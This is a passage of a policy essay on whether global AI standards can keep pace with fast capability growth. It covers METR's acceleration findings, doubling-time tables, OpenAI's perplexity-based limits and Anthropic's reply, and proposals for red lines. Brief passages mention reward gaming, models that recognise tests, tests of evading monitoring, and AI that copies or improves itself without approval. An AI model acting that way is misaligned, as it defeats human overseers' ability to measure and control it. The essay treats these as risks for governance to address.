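The most effective penalties in these cases come from governments and companies that control access to something others need, such as European airports or dollar bank accounts. With AI, the equivalents are cloud computing, app stores, advanced chips and large markets. Losing access to any of these would hurt most small developers.

The threat would be weaker against a developer backed by a powerful government. The minimum tax is the clearest example, and FATF's treatment of the United States is another. FATF's reviewers found in 2016 that American law did far too little to reveal who really owned companies, but FATF has never put the country on its lists.

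Exclusion also works differently for software, because a downloaded model keeps working after its developer has lost every customer. A banned airline still needs places to land, and its aircraft soon stop flying without spare parts. But exclusion is as serious a threat to hospitals and banks that use AI as it is to airlines. A hospital or bank can lose its licence, insurance or access to payments, and it cannot move its patients or depositors to another country.

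## Can standards be agreed in time?

Governments took almost thirty years to bring the chemical weapons ban into force. Nerve agents changed little in that time, but AI models change within months. A slow agreement on AI could therefore cover systems that nobody uses any more, or come too late for people to control the ones they do use.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a new technology cheaply, but they cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, so many companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Lead in petrol was one of his examples. Refiners began adding it in the 1920s, when a ban would have cost fairly little. Fifty years later, carmakers had designed engines around leaded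 fuel. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Collingridge expected most forecasts to fail. He advised choosing policies and designs that people can easily correct when they discover a mistake, rather than having governments try harder to predict the future.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls its version of this problem an "evidence dilemma", because evidence about AI may arrive too late for governments to act on. The early period, when a technology is still easy to control, is much shorter for AI than it was for petrol. Electricity took decades to reach most homes, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Most countries also lack the experts to assess the most capable models, so they must wait for others to collect evidence.

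Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase in the second International AI Safety Report, but they also warn that a government that acts too early can entrench measures that don't work.

### What people mean by a critical point

Politicians and company leaders often warn that AI is approaching a point after which rules will no longer help. They mean at least four different things by this, and a standard could be agreed in time for one of them but too late for another.

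Many AI researchers worry most about AI that improves itself without human direction. Each model would help build its successor sooner, leaving less time to check that the current one is safe. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though staff said they still used AI mainly as an assistant.

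Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster.

Even if the findings are right, they don't show that AI progress will accelerate uncontrollably. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took them as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as weaker evidence that an explosion in AI progress would follow. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, so a shortage of computing power could still slow it down.

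Some AI developers name in advance the capabilities they would consider too dangerous to release, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. To test for this, a developer can ask novices to carry out part of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without it, and compare how often they succeed. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out such help. This is evidence more of uncertainty than of danger. But if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the critical point is the day of publication.

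Dependence too deep to undo is closest to what Collingridge had in mind. Guterres said in Geneva that "we may be the last generation able to set the terms" on which people and machines coexist, according to Geo News' *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future* (2026). More than a billion people use conversational AI each week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This shows how popular AI is but not how hard it would be to stop using it. A person can change chatbots in an afternoon, but a hospital that has trained no radiologists for ten years could not quickly go back to having people read its scans. Such dependence would build up at a different speed in each profession.

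Others fear that companies will become too powerful to regulate. Guterres said in Barbados that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", dpa-AFX reported. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said it was already too late to prevent this, although she thought governments willing to legislate could still restrain the companies. The evidence mostly concerns the concentration of AI development in private companies, which produced 91% of notable AI models, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

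A company with a large market share is still subject to the law. The American government got Anthropic to switch off its newest models in one evening. Barbados could not have done that, so the companies may already be too powerful for some governments but not others.

### Doubts about a critical point

In September 2026, President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Other sceptics have offered more evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared popular forecasts with what OpenAI and Google had published about AI's work inside their companies. Naam found that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

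METR's own tests give the sceptics some support. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction takes this kind of judgement, so AI may speed up coding long before it can run a laboratory. Bengio, who takes the dangers seriously, told reporters that AI's abilities might plateau, which would give other countries time to catch up.

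If the sceptics are right, governments have longer to agree on rules for the most extreme dangers. They would still have reason to hurry with rules for ordinary dangers. A lender using biased software, for example, unfairly turns down more loan applicants every month, whether or not AI ever reaches a critical point.

### How far AI moves while a committee works

If a standard takes *L* months to write and AI's capability doubles every *D* months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(*L/D*) before the standard is published. ISO normally allows a project up to 36 months. If capability doubles every six months, it doubles six times in that time and ends up 64 times as high.

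METR measures a model's capability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January and found that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's report on that update gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot, close to the 131-day figure.

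If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every 131 days, it will double about 8.4 times during a 36-month project, a 330-fold increase. If models could do one-hour tasks when the committee first met, they would be able to do two months of full-time work by the end of the project.

| Time to agree | Growth if doubling takes 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months (ISO's shortest route) | 3-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold |
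| 12 months (Guterres's target for a framework) | 4-fold | 7-fold | 17-fold |
| 36 months (ISO's normal limit) | 48-fold | 330-fold | 5,000-fold |

The bottom row is too uncertain to use as a forecast because its result changes a hundredfold depending on the year the trend starts. Comparing the rows is more useful. At the middle rate, cutting the work from three years to one reduces the growth from 330-fold to 7-fold.

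METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure the time horizon mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and can be scored automatically. Models do worse on messier work. The people timed on the tasks were skilled but new to each one, so an employee who knew the project would usually have been faster. The measure also uses a 50% success rate, which is far too low for a hospital.

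Long tasks are the hardest to measure. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also argues that the group of people METR timed was very small and unrepresentative.

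Equal multiples don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizon also doesn't measure danger, so a 330-fold increase doesn't mean that a model is 330 times as likely to help someone make a weapon.

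How quickly a standard goes out of date depends on what it covers. A test of whether a model can break into a particular network becomes useless once every model passes it. A common format for incident reports, or a requirement to test skin-cancer software on dark skin, could last for decades.

### Acting early or waiting

A rule set early may turn out to be wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Those models would have fallen below the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, even if it had still been in force.

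Whether it is better to act early or wait depends heavily on how easily people can undo each mistake. Suppose a proposed rule has an 80% chance of turning out to be unnecessary, in which case it does 1 unit of harm a month. If the rule expires after two years, the expected harm is 80% of 24, or about 19. If governments need ten years to repeal it, the expected harm is 80% of 120, or 96. Now suppose that in the other 20% of cases, the rule would prevent 300 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is then 20% of 300, or 60. Acting early is therefore better than waiting if the rule expires after two years, but worse if repeal takes ten.

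These numbers are invented, and real governments don't know the probabilities. But the example shows why an expiry date can matter as much as the content of a rule. It also suggests using early rules mainly where later rules could not repair the damage. For example, a bank can reconsider loans its software wrongly refused, but nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have copied them.

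Delaying a useful product can also do harm. If software finds melanomas in a region with no skin specialists, a two-year wait for approval means some people die of cancers it would have found. A regulator could instead allow the software in a few clinics, with a doctor checking a sample of the results, and stop the trial if the software misses too many melanomas.

Developers have taken a few cautious steps that were easy to reverse. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI said it lost ground to competitors because of the pause and did not know whether other laboratories were being as careful.

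### Thresholds agreed in advance

Governments could save time by agreeing on safeguards for a given level of capability before any model reaches it. When one does, the safeguards would take effect without another round of talks. The leaders who signed the Call for Control want something like this but did not name any thresholds.

Anthropic has set itself a safety deadline. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it falls when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August 2026, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

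METR's estimate for October was almost exactly at the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends well below and well above the threshold. Whether it has been crossed may also depend on whether one counts all of the acceleration or only the roughly 80% that METR attributes to AI.

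An international threshold would need rules for such cases. Governments could agree that safeguards apply once the top of the estimated range passes the threshold, unless the developer can show that the true figure is below it. Under that rule, METR's figures would have been enough to trigger the safeguards. Developers would then have a reason to disclose more evidence, because uncertainty would count against them.

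### Choosing a trigger: the argument over perplexity

OpenAI wants the whole industry to agree on such limits. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers stop at a common limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

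A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, which here is about 0.69. A lower score means better predictions.

On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more major new abilities as scores fall to between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He thinks AI could produce many advances in quick succession in pretraining, the early stage of training, as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring would keep up.

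Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on the idea by proposing industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To pass the first limit, a developer would have to show that it can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. Common limits would let a careful company slow down without falling behind its rivals.

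International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not specify the monitoring milestone for his proposed limits or who would verify it. InfoCom adds that OpenAI did not settle how to enforce the limits or what governments would do. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's scores, because they come from its private code.

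Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and can greatly improve it without changing its pretraining score. Kaplan compared OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

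| Model | Pretraining score (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining scores barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A perplexity limit would have reflected very little of the progress between the two models.

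Kaplan also warned that developers would learn to game the measure. If a limit covered only pretraining, they might rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want.

Pachocki had already acknowledged several of these weaknesses, including that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and that laboratories use different data. But his measure has one advantage over Kaplan's index, which is that a developer can calculate it during pretraining. A test of the finished model may reveal a dangerous ability only after the model has it.

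Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based at the company. He also suggested a waiting period before a developer uses a new frontier model to build the next one. The waiting period would not require measuring capability, but an auditor would need to see how the company uses its models internally.

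Using more than one trigger catches more dangerous models but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. Suppose two tests each miss one dangerous model in five and wrongly flag one harmless model in ten. If their mistakes are independent and either test can trigger the safeguards, they miss only one dangerous model in 25 but flag 19% of harmless ones, nearly twice as many as one test alone. In practice their mistakes would probably overlap, since a model that recognises one test may recognise the other.

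Anthropic and OpenAI compete, so each has an interest in a measure that suits its own models. Still, within two weeks they published figures that let outsiders compare their arguments. A committee starting from nothing might have needed a year to find out that a perplexity limit would stop the wrong model.

### Provisional standards, review dates and interim reports

Standards bodies could publish a test before they are sure of it, label it provisional, and let it lapse after two years unless members vote to keep it. ISO can already publish technical specifications without full agreement. A hospital or regulator might treat a provisional test as proof of safety, so the text would have to specify which uses the test is not ready for.

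Review dates work best when governments can change a limit without renegotiating the whole agreement. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, on gases that damage the ozone layer, requires members to review its limits at least every four years in light of new science. Members can tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds all of them without new ratifications. Rich countries first agreed to halve their use of the main gases by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved that deadline to 1996.

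On a smaller scale, the European Commission can similarly change the AI Act's computing threshold for the most capable models without a new law. An AI treaty could give its members the same power, although a government that doesn't want to be outvoted might refuse to join. Four years between reviews would also be too long for frontier models.

Interim reports need the least agreement, because a company can publish figures before anyone decides what level is too high. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three ways to measure how fast AI is advancing (Infobae, *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA*, 2026).

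- Automation: Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work and took some part in more than 90%.
- Oversight: Monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions that Anthropic's AI agents made. More than a billion decisions were included, so this comes to over 20,000 blocked decisions.
- Computing power: Safety work used 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in one week of July.

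A single report gives little evidence of whether these levels are safe, because a low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many decisions it should block. But if Anthropic published the same figures every three months, governments could see whether automation was growing faster than oversight. They would also need other developers to use the same definitions and an auditor to check the numbers.

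The UN panel's short briefs do something similar for the science. Both kinds of report can save a committee months of collecting evidence once governments decide to act, though neither can make a developer stop.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 more than 200 people and over 70 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The French group CeSIA, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the call. InfoCom reported that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and individual researchers and staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

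The experts calling for AI "red lines" gave examples and left the final list to governments. Some examples were about how people use AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others were about the systems themselves, such as AI that copies itself or significantly improves itself without explicit human approval. People would also need to be able to shut down any system immediately if they lost control of it. The organisers wanted a clear list of bans, independent verification and an international body to oversee them, according to Mezha's *Експерти закликали світові уряди визначити "червоні лінії"*.

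By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement. In late November, Guterres was still asking them to start discussing a broader framework for AI risk, and the United States remained opposed to global control.

Governments had already accepted parts of the list before the call. The United States and China agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, and UNESCO's members opposed social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021, though neither text is legally binding. The closest new commitment is the Paris Call of November 2026, in which developers promised to have ways to shut down their models. Two weeks after its launch, Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, dpa-AFX reported. He wanted access to markets to depend on accepting its principles, which would give the promise more force.

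Fifteen months was probably enough time to agree on a short list of bans, but not to build a system for checking compliance. Governments could have agreed on the list first and worked on verification afterwards, as they did with money-laundering rules. At first, nobody could have confirmed that companies were obeying the bans, but national lawmakers would have had a common text to put into law.
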